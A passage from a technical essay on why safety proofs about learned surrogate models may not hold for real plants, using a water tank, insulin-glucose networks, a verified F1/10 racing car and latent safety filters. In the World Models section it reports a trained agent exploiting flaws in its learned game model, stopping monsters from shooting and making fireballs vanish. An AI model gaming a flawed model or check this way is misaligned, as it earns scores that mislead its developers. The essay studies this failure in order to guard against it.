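A fitted surrogate doesn't contain the plant's runs, because it predicts a single next state for each state and input, and the plant usually goes somewhere slightly different. Showing that no run of the surrogate fails therefore leaves the plant's runs unexamined. Repeated refitting doesn't fix this, because it only brings the surrogate closer to the plant where someone has tested it. We needed the rule itself to build the bands above, and we have no such rule for a measured plant. A surrogate with a certified error bound, as in Mathiesen and colleagues' work, does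 contain the runs of the equations it replaces, but not those of the physical plant.

FLEXIFAL stops when it finds a real failure or runs out of time, and it reports a timeout as a failed search. ARIsTEO returns either a failing test or nothing. Neither algorithm has an outcome that means "safe", so a run that finds no failure shouldn't be read that way.

People do without containment because it takes a long time to establish. Menghi and colleagues mention an abstraction method that took more than ten hours to verify one of the small smart-home models in their comparison, and consider such methods too slow for models like the satellite's.

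### Plants on which nobody can replay the failure

All the replays so far took place in simulators. Kundu and colleagues write of checking counterexamples on the "actual CPS" (cyber-physical system), but they run a Simulink model or a similar description of the system. They count a counterexample as "real" if it also produces a failure in the simulator. If the simulator is wrong about the machine, a counterexample can be wrongly labeled real or not real.

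Replaying a counterexample on the physical system may be unsafe or impossible. Nobody will give a patient an insulin dose that a network predicts to be fatal, or drive an occupied car into a predicted collision. Sometimes the starting state can't be reproduced, as when a counterexample begins with a certain glucose concentration in the "remote chamber" of the glucose equations, which no doctor can set.

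The team can then use a simulator instead, but it can often get some evidence from the plant as well. A predicted failure usually starts with several harmless steps, and the team can run just those. In the tank, the pessimistic surrogate predicts 1.15 m after one step from 1 m, and the gauge shows 1.10 m. After four steps it predicts 1.44 m and the gauge shows 1.30 m, still 30 cm below the rim. The engineer can close the valve there, having learned that the surrogate overpredicts at these levels. The counterexample could still be real, because the tank might behave differently further up, but the engineer can refit the surrogate with the new data and run the verifier again. If the plant had matched the predictions up to the highest level the engineer was willing to try, it would be prudent to treat the overflow as real.

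Existing records can also help if they contain steps close to those in the counterexample, though they usually cover the early steps better than the last ones before a crash. Sometimes basic knowledge of the plant is enough. For example, some of Kushner and colleagues' glucose networks learned that insulin raises blood sugar. If such a network predicts dangerously high glucose because the controller gave insulin, we can tell that the prediction is wrong without testing it on a patient.

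If none of this settles the question, the team can assume that the failure is real and change the controller. For the tank this does little harm, since the water only stands a bit lower than it needs to. But changing the controller isn't the cautious choice for every plant. Blood sugar can be too low as well as too high, and low blood sugar can kill within hours. If a network wrongly predicts high glucose and the team responds by raising the insulin dose, they make the patient less safe.

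### Failures that the surrogate does not predict

Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, searched for failures in the simulator itself. They designed an automatic brake for a simulated car whose camera network estimates the distance to traffic cones. The brake was safe in their first surrogate, which assumed perfect distance estimates. In the simulator, the network sometimes underestimated the distance to faraway cones, so the car braked hard and the car behind ran into it. The surrogate did not include the car behind, so searching it could not have found this crash.

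They used such crashes to model the camera's errors and redesigned the brake until the search found no more failures within a fixed number of attempts. They call this a success, but concede that a lack of counterexamples doesn't always guarantee safety. The method also needs a simulator fast enough for a search, and a search with the satellite model, which takes 84 minutes per run, would be very slow.

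Replaying the surrogate's counterexamples on the plant finds only pessimistic errors, where the surrogate predicts a failure that doesn't happen, so each round of refitting corrects errors of that kind. Where the surrogate wrongly predicts a safe run, the verifier returns no counterexample, and there is nothing to replay on the plant.

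## How a correct proof can certify an unsafe plant

A surrogate is optimistic if it predicts safe behavior where the plant behaves unsafely. A proof about an optimistic surrogate can be correct, but taking it as evidence that an unsafe plant is safe gives false assurance. Rechecking the proof doesn't help, because every step is valid. Knowing how surrogates become optimistic is more useful, because each cause leaves different evidence and a check that catches one can miss another.

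### Where the records stop

The tank's surrogate predicts a next level of 0.8 × level + 0.3, and the proof shows that this level never exceeds 1.5 m. Suppose the operators have always opened an emergency drain when the gauge passed 1.2 m, and stopped recording at that point. Every recorded step then starts at 1.2 m or lower. Suppose also that an old float valve lets in extra water above that height, which adds 0.05 m per step. The real tank follows the surrogate's rule up to 1.2 m and a different one above it:

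next level = 0.8 × level + 0.35.

The surrogate fits every record exactly, and the proof stands. From a start at 1 m, the levels in metres are:

| Step | Surrogate | Real tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.180 | 1.180 |
| 3 | 1.244 | 1.244 |
| 4 | 1.295 | 1.345 |
| 5 | 1.336 | 1.426 |
| 6 | 1.369 | 1.491 |
| 7 | 1.395 | 1.543 |
| 8 | 1.416 | 1.584 |
| 9 | 1.433 | 1.617 |

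The two columns first differ at step 4 because it is the first step to start above 1.2 m. At step 9 the water runs over the 1.6 m rim, while the surrogate predicts a level 17 cm below the rim.

Engineers usually judge a surrogate by its error on records held out of training. Here that error is zero because those records also stop at 1.2 m, and ten times as much data from normal operation would still give zero. Engineers can find the problem by comparing the region the proof relies on with the region the records cover, which requires no tests on the plant. The proof uses levels up to 1.5 m, so it depends on 30 cm of tank for which there is no data.

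The comparison is harder with several variables. Kushner and colleagues describe the region where a network's outputs are valid as roughly the convex hull of its training points, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them. A point inside that shape can still be far from any record. In their data, single insulin entries went up to 5.17 units, but 98% of them were below 0.1 units, and only 6% of the glucose readings were in the dangerously low range. A dose of 3 units at low glucose may therefore pass a range check even though hardly any records are near it. Counting the records close to each part of the reachable set is safer.

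### A small average error

Now suppose the operators were slower with the drain a few times, so ten of the 10,000 recorded steps start above 1.2 m, at around 1.4 m. The data then include the float valve's effect, but the trained model may still fail to capture it.

Training usually minimises the average squared prediction error. *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Gao and Pajic, 2020), for example, fits its networks by minimising this error averaged over all sampled runs and time steps. A model with a low average error can still have a few large errors, and a safety proof depends on the largest error in the region that the closed loop visits.

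If the other 9,990 steps start at levels spread evenly between 0 and 1.2 m, the straight line with the lowest average squared error has a slope of 0.8003 instead of 0.8. Its predicted level settles at 1.502 m instead of 1.5 m, so the proof still goes through. The root mean square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) is 1.6 mm, which looks excellent for a tank more than 1.5 m deep, but the error at the ten steps that matter is still about 5 cm. A neural network can bend where a straight line can't, but bending to fit ten steps in 10,000 would barely reduce its average error, and a surrogate kept small for the verifier can only bend in a few places.

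A list of the model's largest errors and where they occur reveals large errors on rare steps. An average over held-out data doesn't, because those steps are as rare there as in training. For the tank, the ten worst predictions all start above 1.2 m, inside the region the proof relies on. If the list shows no large errors, that is weaker evidence, because the model's largest error may be larger than any recorded, and bounding it takes more work.

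In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) write a safety case (a structured argument with its evidence) for the network that predicts glucose in an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically. One requirement is that the mean prediction error stay below a threshold set by experts. Others come from physiology, for instance that glucose can't change faster than the body allows and that insulin has an inverse effect on it. They state these physiological requirements over the network's inputs and outputs and check them by formal verification, so a low mean error isn't enough to meet them.

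### Choosing the controller that passes

Engineers rarely verify just one controller. They train one, the verifier rejects it, and they retrain, often on the failures the verifier found, until a version passes. That version is safe in the surrogate. It may also be safe on the plant, or it may have ended up in states where the surrogate's errors make it look safer than it is. Retraining doesn't distinguish these cases, because the verifier finds only failures that occur in the surrogate.

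Suppose the tank's owner wants to store as much water as possible, and the controller has an adjustable setting c. The surrogate predicts a next level of 0.8 × level + c, so the predicted level settles at 5c. An optimiser that raises c while the proof still holds stops just short of 0.32, with a predicted level just under 1.6 m. Raising the level that far takes the tank outside the region where the surrogate is exact. The real tank's float valve adds 25 cm to the predicted level, and the tank overflows. A setting of 0.23 would have kept the level at or below 1.15 m, where the surrogate is exact, and the proof would have been true of the tank.

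Choosing a controller because it passes verification can yield an unsafe one even when the surrogate has no such gap. For example, suppose twenty different controllers would each really let the water peak at 1.65 m, and the surrogate's predicted peak for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Each controller then has about a 16% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 97% if the errors are independent. Controllers tested on one surrogate share some of its errors, so the real figure would be lower, but trying more candidates always raises it.

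The best-known demonstration is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent to survive in a scenario of VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, where monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. Using 10,000 recorded episodes of random play, one network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. A small controller with 1,088 parameters was trained entirely inside this learned model of the game, then tested in the real game. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. The temperature setting controls how random the model's predictions are.

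| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 ± 108 in the real game, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better there than random play, despite near-perfect scores in the model.

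The table mixes the effect of selection with the effect of a model that is optimistic about every controller. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the agent does, so even an unselected controller looks safe. A verifier could prove that the agent survives in that model, but the proof would not show that it survives in the game. Selection is clearer in Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, where the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting in some episodes and could make a fireball vanish as it formed. They point out that the agent could read the model's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find, and that a trained agent tends to reach states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

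Their model had about six million parameters and the game was simple, so the scores are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current world models. Later evidence suggests that the effect persists. In an informal toy version of the experiment, cybertronai found that skills learned in the model stopped transferring once they removed the random noise from its predictions. They also limited runs in the model to 40 steps, because it had trained on episodes of about 22 steps and its errors built up in longer runs. Kötz and colleagues warned in 2026 that a search for failures tends to find a model's mistakes. The same effect occurs in a search for successes, which finds the mistakes that favor the controller.

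Neither of the usual checks shows whether the controller has moved the plant into states where the surrogate is wrong. The surrogate's test error was measured before the controller existed, on states that earlier controllers visited. Further runs inside the surrogate, even millions of them, repeat its mistakes. A second surrogate can expose errors that the two don't share, but two networks fitted to the tank's records would both miss the float valve. The team can detect the problem by measuring the surrogate's error on steps that the finished controller takes on the plant, starting with short and harmless stretches. If that error is clearly larger than the error on the old test data, the controller has probably moved to where the surrogate is wrong. The team should also report how many controllers the verifier rejected before one passed.

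### Insulin arrives with the meal

A surrogate can also be wrong where records are plentiful. It learns from data on what happened together, but control requires predicting the effects of the controller's own inputs. For example, the glucose networks learned the wrong sign for insulin's effect because people dose before meals.

Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, reproduce the problem with one equation. A quantity y rises with an input x₁, which plays the part of carbohydrate, and falls with an input x₂, which plays the part of insulin:

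$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + x_1 - x_2, \qquad x_2 \approx 1.5\,x_1.$$

Because the inputs rise and fall together, x₁ − x₂ is about −0.5x₁ in all the data. The expression −2x₁ + x₂ is also about −0.5x₁. A model that learns

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y - 2x_1 + x_2$$

therefore predicts the records almost as well, with both effects reversed. Only data in which one input changes without the other can separate the two equations, and records of ordinary treatment contain few such cases.

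Zou and colleagues then tested models on data from 78 adults with type 1 diabetes, using the half hour after exercise. They used each model to predict which of three hypothetical changes, such as 0, 50 or 100 grams of extra carbohydrate, would lead to the highest average glucose. Random guessing is wrong 67% of the time. Most of the neural and part-neural models trained only to predict glucose were not significantly better than that, although the part-neural ones generally had the lowest prediction errors. One part-neural model kept a physiological model's structure of which variables may influence which, but still got the direction of carbohydrate's effect wrong, predicting that eating nothing would raise glucose the most. Also penalising wrong rankings during training greatly improved the rankings, and the part-neural models predicted glucose about as well as before over a wide range of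 penalties.

Kushner and colleagues had used a verifier to find the wrong signs in their networks, which predict glucose an hour ahead from half an hour of glucose readings and insulin doses. To test whether more insulin could ever raise a prediction, they gave two copies of the network the same inputs, except that one insulin entry was up to 0.1 units larger in the second copy. The verifier then computed the most by which the second copy's prediction could exceed the first's. If it could never exceed the first's, the network had the right sign everywhere in the tested region.

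They tested three versions: an ordinary network, one whose first layer processes insulin and glucose separately, and one with the same layout but weights restricted so that insulin can only lower predicted glucose. The separate-layer design comes from Dutta and colleagues and imitates how insulin builds up in the body. The RMSEs were 46, 47 and 46 mg/dL, too close to choose between the versions on accuracy. The first two violated the rule that insulin can only lower the prediction. In the second, despite its physiological design, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the prediction by about 25 mg/dL.

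One of their counterexamples uses glucose readings from a trial participant, which fell from 81 to 43 mg/dL in half an hour. Raising a single insulin entry from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the surrogate's prediction from 181 to 208 mg/dL. But 43 mg/dL is dangerously low, and more insulin lowers it further. If a controller gives insulin when glucose is low, it could kill the patient even with a correct proof that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL in this surrogate.

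These violations also occurred with realistic glucose readings. When Kushner and colleagues restricted the readings to 10,800 sequences from the trial, the worst violations were nearly as large. The sign was still wrong even though they had removed the sequences in which someone recorded a meal between the inputs and the predicted reading. The violations were smaller when glucose was high. They suggest this is likely because people often take insulin without eating to lower high glucose, so those records show insulin's real effect.

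In newer data, the insulin pump can cause the confusion. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, used six to eight weeks of records from each of 25 people whose pumps adjusted insulin automatically. These pumps give more insulin when glucose is already rising, so the records again link insulin with high glucose. When glucose was 180 mg/dL or more, they added a hypothetical 2-unit dose to the inputs and counted how often the forecast fell or stayed the same, as it should. The errors below are for forecasts 30 and 60 minutes ahead with complete insulin records, and the last column pools all settings.

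| Model | Typical error, 30 min (mg/dL) | Typical error, 60 min (mg/dL) | Forecasts that moved the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 15.81 | 23.00 | 11% |
| Transformer | 16.03 | 24.27 | 41% |
| Convolutional network | 16.23 | 23.66 | 71% |
| PMB-NN | 16.24 | 25.00 | 85% |
| LSTM | 17.52 | 24.41 | 1% |
| Physiological equation alone | 18.89 | 28.01 | 100% |

GRU and LSTM are networks that read a sequence step by step. PMB-NN, the paper's own model, is a convolutional network trained to agree partly with a simple physiological equation. The GRU has the lowest error in both columns, but its forecast went up in about nine out of ten cases when it should have gone down. Someone choosing a surrogate by accuracy would have chosen the GRU. The equation scores 100% on direction because its form fixes the signs, but it has the largest errors.

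Changing one input and watching the prediction reveals a wrong sign. Prediction error on held-out records doesn't, because the same habits and the same pump produced both those records and the training records. Zhang and colleagues change inputs only at recorded moments, which is quick, while a verifier covers a whole region. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) trains with a penalty on wrong signs and increases it until the network passes the verifier. Retraining until the verifier accepts does no harm here, because the verifier directly checks the sign, which is a property of the network itself.

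Even a network that ignores insulin passes the sign test, because an unchanged forecast counts as correct. In PMB-NN, a dose of 2 units lowered the typical 60-minute forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL. That may be too little, depending on the patient, and a surrogate that understates insulin's effect underestimates the risk of low glucose even when the sign is correct. Bagheri and colleagues therefore also require that glucose change by more than a set amount within a set time after a dose. All these tests need someone who knows the correct response beforehand, which is easy for insulin but harder for a new machine. If nobody knows it, the team has to vary the input deliberately and independently of everything else, which is possible only to a limited extent with a patient.

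### Causes outside the surrogate's state

Like the lane-following network on an icy road, a surrogate can't respond to a variable it doesn't receive, so it makes the same prediction for two situations that differ only in that variable.

The networks of Kushner and colleagues use inputs from the past 30 minutes, but injected insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working and can stay active for seven hours or more. Someone who took a large dose an hour ago and someone who took none can therefore have the same inputs, and the network predicts the same glucose for both. It will tend to underestimate the risk of low glucose for the person who took the dose. Zhang and colleagues use three hours of history and a running estimate of the insulin still active. Zou and colleagues use four hours, because most fast-acting insulin lasts about that long. They also list influences on glucose that their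 records don't fully capture, including stress, sleep and hormone cycles, and note that some kinds of exercise trigger processes that the standard simulator leaves out.

Such a hidden condition, often called a mode, can go unnoticed in the tank too. Suppose there is no float valve, but a neighbour's pump feeds the tank during one step in ten. Inflow adds 0.29 m in ordinary steps and 0.39 m when the pump runs, an average of 0.30 m. A surrogate fitted to the average is again 0.8 × level + 0.3, so the proof is the same as before. Without the pump, the water settles at 1.45 m. If the pump then runs for two steps in a row, the level rises to 1.55 m and then 1.63 m, and the tank overflows.

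Comparing the reachable set with the records does not reveal the problem here, since the records can cover every level up to the rim. The average signed error is exactly zero. But the predictions are about 1 cm too high in most steps and 9 cm too low in the rest, and the large errors occur in consecutive steps if the pump stays on for a while. An engineer could see that something is switching on and off by plotting the errors over time or by repeating the same step several times on different days.

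If the pump was off throughout the recording period, the records contain no evidence of it. Slow changes cause the same difficulty. *Staying Alive* (2025) studies a network trained on five years of data from a simulated patient with type 2 diabetes, whose sensitivity to insulin then falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over a year. The network does not take sensitivity as an input. As sensitivity falls, insulin lowers the patient's glucose less than the network predicts, so the network underestimates the risk of high glucose. If sensitivity rises, as it does after exercise, the network underestimates the risk of low glucose, which is the more urgent danger. Any test on the original five years of data would miss both errors.

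The obvious fix is to make the hidden quantity an input and prove safety for its whole range, but existing tools limit this. *Vancomycert* (Sirman et al., 2026) studies a drug-delivery system in which absorption and elimination rates vary with a patient's kidney function, weight and age. It notes that current network verifiers only handle properties written as linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, which excludes this kind of variation, and it uses a theorem prover for that part of the argument. Someone must also know that the quantity matters, and the people who run the plant are often a better source for this than its data. For the tank, asking them what else is connected to the pipe would be enough.

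## What happened when verified and filtered controllers ran on hardware

The tank and glucose network examples show how a correct proof can mislead, but not how often verified controllers fail on real machines. Measuring that requires verifying controllers, running them on the plant and counting the failures. The most informative study of this kind modeled the plant with hand-written equations, so its results measure the gap between proof and machine without the errors a learned model would add.

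### Twelve controllers for a small racing car

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) used the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car has a LiDAR sensor, which sends out laser rays and measures the distance to the first thing each ray hits. Ten times a second, a neural controller read 21 of these distances and chose a steering angle. The throttle stayed constant, which gave a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

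Their plant model uses the bicycle model for motion, with constants fitted to the car. For sensing, it uses geometry to compute how far each ray travels before it meets a wall, given the car's position and heading in a hallway. They trained the controllers on this model by reinforcement learning, six with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3, a later variant designed to train more stably.

The researchers tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway would drive for seven seconds, around a right-angle turn, without ever coming within 0.3 m of a wall. Their verifier, Verisig, could not handle the whole strip at once, so they cut it into pieces 0.5 cm wide, and into narrower pieces where that failed. Verisig found proofs for seven of the twelve controllers. For four others it had no answer after ten hours on the narrowest pieces, and on the last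 one it crashed. The missing proofs do not show that those five controllers are unsafe.

They then drove each controller 20 times in a hallway with the modelled dimensions, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway left as it was. Metal and other shiny surfaces can deflect a laser ray, and the car then reads the missing ray as open space. The sensing model leaves out this effect.

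| Training algorithm | Proof found? | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | yes | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | no | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | yes | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | no | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | | 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

The seven controllers with proofs were safe in 64 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and in 47 of 70 with them uncovered. One controller's safe runs fell from 9 of 10 to none.

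If the car started inside the strip, each of the 29 crashes by these seven controllers means that the car or its sensor deviated from the model at some point. Ivanov and colleagues looked for the deviation in the recorded scans and found missing rays, even in a crash with the surfaces covered, because some reflections remained.

The count also uses a weaker safety criterion than the theorem. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, but the theorem's conclusion is that the car stays at least 0.3 m away. A run that passed 10 cm from the wall counts as safe even though it violates that conclusion.

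### Did a proof predict safer driving?

In the covered hallway, controllers with proofs were safe in 91% of runs, and controllers without proofs were safe in 45 of 50 runs, or 90%. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the verification result there is "strongly correlated with safe performance", because only about 10% of the runs ended in a crash and the crashes were spread evenly over the controllers. But a correlation would require the two groups' safety rates to differ, and they were nearly the same.

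The covered runs support the more modest claim that the model described the car and the hallway well once most reflections were gone. All twelve controllers were probably safe in the model, and Verisig proved this for seven.

In the uncovered hallway, controllers with proofs were safe in 67% of runs, against 58% for those without. As the table shows, this gap comes from the training algorithm. TD3 controllers were safe in nine runs out of ten with or without a proof, and five of the seven proofs were for TD3 controllers. Among DDPG controllers, those with proofs did worse, with 2 safe runs out of 20 against 20 out of 40. Only two DDPG controllers had proofs, which is too few to conclude that a proof makes a car less safe. Still, the results show no sign that a proof helped once the sensor became unreliable.

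How hard a proof was may be more informative than whether one exists. All five proofs for TD3 controllers worked with the starting positions divided into pieces 0.5 cm wide, while both DDPG proofs needed pieces of 0.2 cm. A verifier needs narrow pieces when a small change in starting position leads to a large change in what the controller does, and such a controller may also overreact to a missing ray. Ivanov and colleagues make this connection for two of their DDPG controllers. It's plausible, but every controller that was easy to verify was trained with TD3, so the experiment can't separate ease of proof from the training algorithm.

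They also tried to reproduce the crashes in simulation by deleting five random rays around the turn. Four of the controllers stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real uncovered hallway, the same four stayed safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of 10. The simulation ranked the controllers in the right order, so by then they knew roughly what was wrong with their model. They could not train a controller that coped with the missing rays, and left that as an open problem.

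### Learning the reflections from data

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), two of whom had worked on the first study, used its recordings to take up the problem in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*. They kept the hand-written model and added a neural network that predicts which rays go missing, so the part of the model that had failed was now learned.

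The researchers had 115 recorded runs but no record of the car's position, so they estimated it from the scans, using the same motion and LiDAR equations as before. For each moment, they computed the scan expected from the geometry and marked every recorded ray that differed from it by more than a threshold. They trained the network to predict these marks from the car's position, its heading and the expected scan. In simulation, each ray the network marks is set to the LiDAR's maximum range, the reading that a reflected ray gives on the car.

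They trained five networks of different sizes, simulated all twelve controllers with each, and compared the results with the real runs. The last column gives the lowest and highest figures among the five networks.

| Controller (units per layer, number) | Safe real runs | Safe simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64, first | 0% | 8–25% |
| DDPG, 64, second | 20% | 20–43% |
| DDPG, 64, third | 80% | 82–97% |
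| DDPG, 128, first | 80% | 62–75% |
| DDPG, 128, second | 40% | 84–89% |
| DDPG, 128, third | 0% | 27–32% |
| TD3, 64, first | 90% | 64–100% |
| TD3, 64, second | 90% | 74–92% |
| TD3, 64, third | 90% | 72–100% |
| TD3, 128, first | 90% | 95–100% |
| TD3, 128, second | 90% | 78–98% |
| TD3, 128, third | 90% | 86–100% |

For eleven of the twelve controllers, the simulation separates those that mostly crash from those that mostly don't. This improves on the original sensing model, in which a controller with a proof never crashes. The twelfth, the second DDPG controller with 128 units, was safe in 4 of 10 real runs but in 84% to 89% of simulated ones. If its true rate were 88%, a result as bad as 4 out of 10 would occur about once in 2,500 tries, so the learned model overestimates this controller's safety. The cruder method of deleting five random rays had given 51%, which is much closer.

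Waite and colleagues had too little data to hold out a test set, so they trained on all 115 runs. They argue that the simulated runs partly serve as a test, because the simulated car strays from the recorded paths. That is a fair point, but the crashes in the comparison are also in the training data, and all the data come from one hallway with one set of shiny surfaces. The agreement is evidence that the network can reproduce that hallway's reflections, but it is very weak evidence that the network could do the same in another hallway.

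Fitting the scans better did not bring the simulated safety rates closer to the real ones. The smallest network got every ray right in 61% of scans and the largest in 100%, but the average gap between simulated and real safety rates was about 14 or 15 percentage points for all five networks. With ten real runs per controller, a single crash changes the real rate by ten points, so the tests couldn't have revealed a small improvement.

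They also compared the steering angles that a controller chooses for a modelled scan and for the real one. The difference is small on average, but at some moments it equals the full steering range of 30 degrees, and a proof must cover those moments too.

For the proof, they used the second TD3 controller with 64 units and a middle-sized noise model, which gets 87% of scans entirely right. They had trained noise models of several sizes, partly to find the largest that Verisig could handle. They also put a small "denoiser" network in front of the controller to try to restore the missing rays. Verisig then proved that the car gets around the turn from any starting point in the 20 cm strip. They ended the verified stretch about where the recordings end because they don't trust the noise model beyond that point.

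In 2019, Verisig split the strip into 40 pieces for this controller, and the proof took about 90 hours of computing in total. With the noise model and the denoiser, the proof needed 8,236 pieces averaging three hours each, or about 2.8 years if run one after another. Most of the computing in such proofs comes from the sensing model, because a ray that might hit either of two walls creates two cases, and each needs its own proof. The learned faults add more such cases.

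Waite and colleagues did not drive a physical car with the verified system, and they leave that experiment to future work. Their crash comparison can't replace it, because those simulations left out the denoiser. The noise model also predicts the same missing rays whenever the car has the same position and heading, so the theorem doesn't cover a ray that reflects on one lap but not on the next.

They write that the 2019 study verified all twelve controllers, but that study's results table lists proofs for seven. Two of the four controllers in their main comparison are among the five with no listed proof.

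### Filters that look ahead in a learned world model

Other researchers use the learned model while the robot is running, without a proof. A safety filter checks each action chosen by whatever is steering the robot, such as a trained policy or a person with a joystick. If the filter predicts that the robot could still avoid failure after the action, it allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes another. In a latent safety filter, the prediction comes from a world model that works on compressed images, as Ha and Schmidhuber's did for the video game. The compressed representation is called the latent state z.

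The filter needs a score for every state. Let ℓ(z) be a safety margin that is negative when the robot has failed, and let z′ be the predicted state after action a. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the score V satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\}.$$

V is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it takes the best available actions from now on. For example, if a tank has water at 1.5 m and a rim at 1.6 m, the current margin is 10 cm. But if even the best available input takes the level to 1.65 m, V is at most −5 cm and the filter should have intervened earlier. For robots with cameras, the filter learns V by reinforcement learning on runs simulated by the world model. This V is an approximation, and nobody proves anything about it.

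Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give a simple example of how a filter that relies on a learned model can fail. A simulated car has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but its world model was trained on images that never show the car entering the rectangle. When they used the model to predict the car driving into the rectangle, the next predicted image showed the car somewhere else, outside the obstacle. A filter that relies on this prediction would not stop the car.

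The model has no data on what happens inside the rectangle, so it predicted something similar to the data it does have. The error is hard to detect afterwards because the predicted state looks ordinary. In another test with the same kind of car, Seo and colleagues tried to flag unfamiliar situations using only the predicted state, and the resulting filter recognised just 56% of the cases in one of the two classes, safe or unsafe. When they used the state and the action together, the filter recognised 87%.

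Their remedy is to treat the model's ignorance as a kind of failure. They train five or ten extra networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network itself expects. Call this disagreement u. The margin becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where κ is a positive constant and ε a threshold, so the margin turns negative as soon as the networks disagree by more than ε. The filter then steers away from unfamiliar situations just as it steers away from known failures. They set ε by conformal prediction, on recorded runs that they had kept out of training. This limits how often familiar steps raise an alarm. It guarantees nothing about how many unfamiliar steps do.

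In simulation, the car had to avoid a circle, with 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones as training data. The filter classed 30% of unsafe states as safe without the uncertainty term and 5% with it. Over about 10,000 starting states, the car stayed safe in 98% of runs without the term and 97% with it. But in the 181 hardest starts, with the car heading for the obstacle, it stayed safe in 63% without the term and 82% with it. The filter with the term had a slight advantage because it used the car's true position to switch the term off outside the modelled area. With 500 random runs instead of 50, both filters were equally accurate, so the term compensates for missing data on failures.

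The next test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The team filtered two policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that imitates 200 safe demonstrations. In the hard version, the blocks vary in size, weight and friction. Each cell gives the share of runs that failed, followed by the share that ran out of time.

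| Policy | No filter | Filter without the term | Filter with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, normal | 41% / 1% | 30% / 1% | 20% / 8% |
| Imitation, normal | 44% / 4% | 51% / 7% | 15% / 28% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard | 52% / 0% | 49% / 0% | 22% / 14% |
| Imitation, hard | 58% / 25% | 62% / 20% | 31% / 31% |

Without the term, the imitation policy failed more often with the filter than with no filter, so a safety component that relies on a bad model can do harm. With the term, failures fell in every row and the share of safe successes rose, but the filter also interfered more. In the first row, it overrode the policy in about 38% of steps, compared with 7% without the term, and more runs timed out.

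Seo and colleagues tested the two filters on a Franka arm playing Jenga. The arm had to pull a block from a wooden tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recorded runs, 90 of which ended in failure. For the main measurement, the team replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, with one of the filters active. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the filter that lacked the uncertainty term and in 8% with the filter that included it. The filters used different thresholds for stepping in, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the team had raised the threshold of the filter without the term to improve its performance.

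This is the clearest hardware result for any method discussed so far, but it is narrow. The experiment replayed only bad sequences, so the 8% is not a failure rate for normal play, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the filter interferes with good moves. With 4 failures in 50, the true rate for such sequences could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The blocks were also arranged nearly the same way every time.

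The paper acknowledges that it has no formal guarantee. It also warns that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, as happened with the glucose networks, and the term does not detect the error if all five networks make the same mistake.

### Verified against a neural model, then driven

None of these experiments ran a controller on hardware after verifying it against a neural-network plant model, which is the test that matters most for surrogates. The racing-car study ran verified controllers on hardware, but its plant model was not a neural network. The follow-up used a model that was partly a neural network, but did not run the verified controllers on a car. The Jenga robot used a learned model, but nothing about it was proved.

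A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that verified several controllers against a neural plant model, ran them on the machine and counted the failures, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest case is Shen and Chou's reachability planner, which they used on a Kuka arm to push a T-shaped object to a goal past a forbidden area, replanning about ten times a second. They report one successful hardware run and call the evaluation qualitative. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95%. The run shows that the computation is fast enough for a real arm, which was its purpose. Shen and Chou suggest adding measured error bounds to the reachable sets.

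The racing-car study suggests how to set up the missing experiment, a hardware comparison of controllers with and without proofs. Both groups should come from the same training method, because otherwise differences between them may come from the method. The team should log the surrogate's one-step error during every run. Ten runs per controller are too few, because telling a 10% crash rate from a 20% one takes about 200 runs in each group, preferably spread over many controllers. At seven seconds per run, those 400 runs would take about 47 minutes of driving, plus time for repairs.

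## The assumptions between the network and the machine

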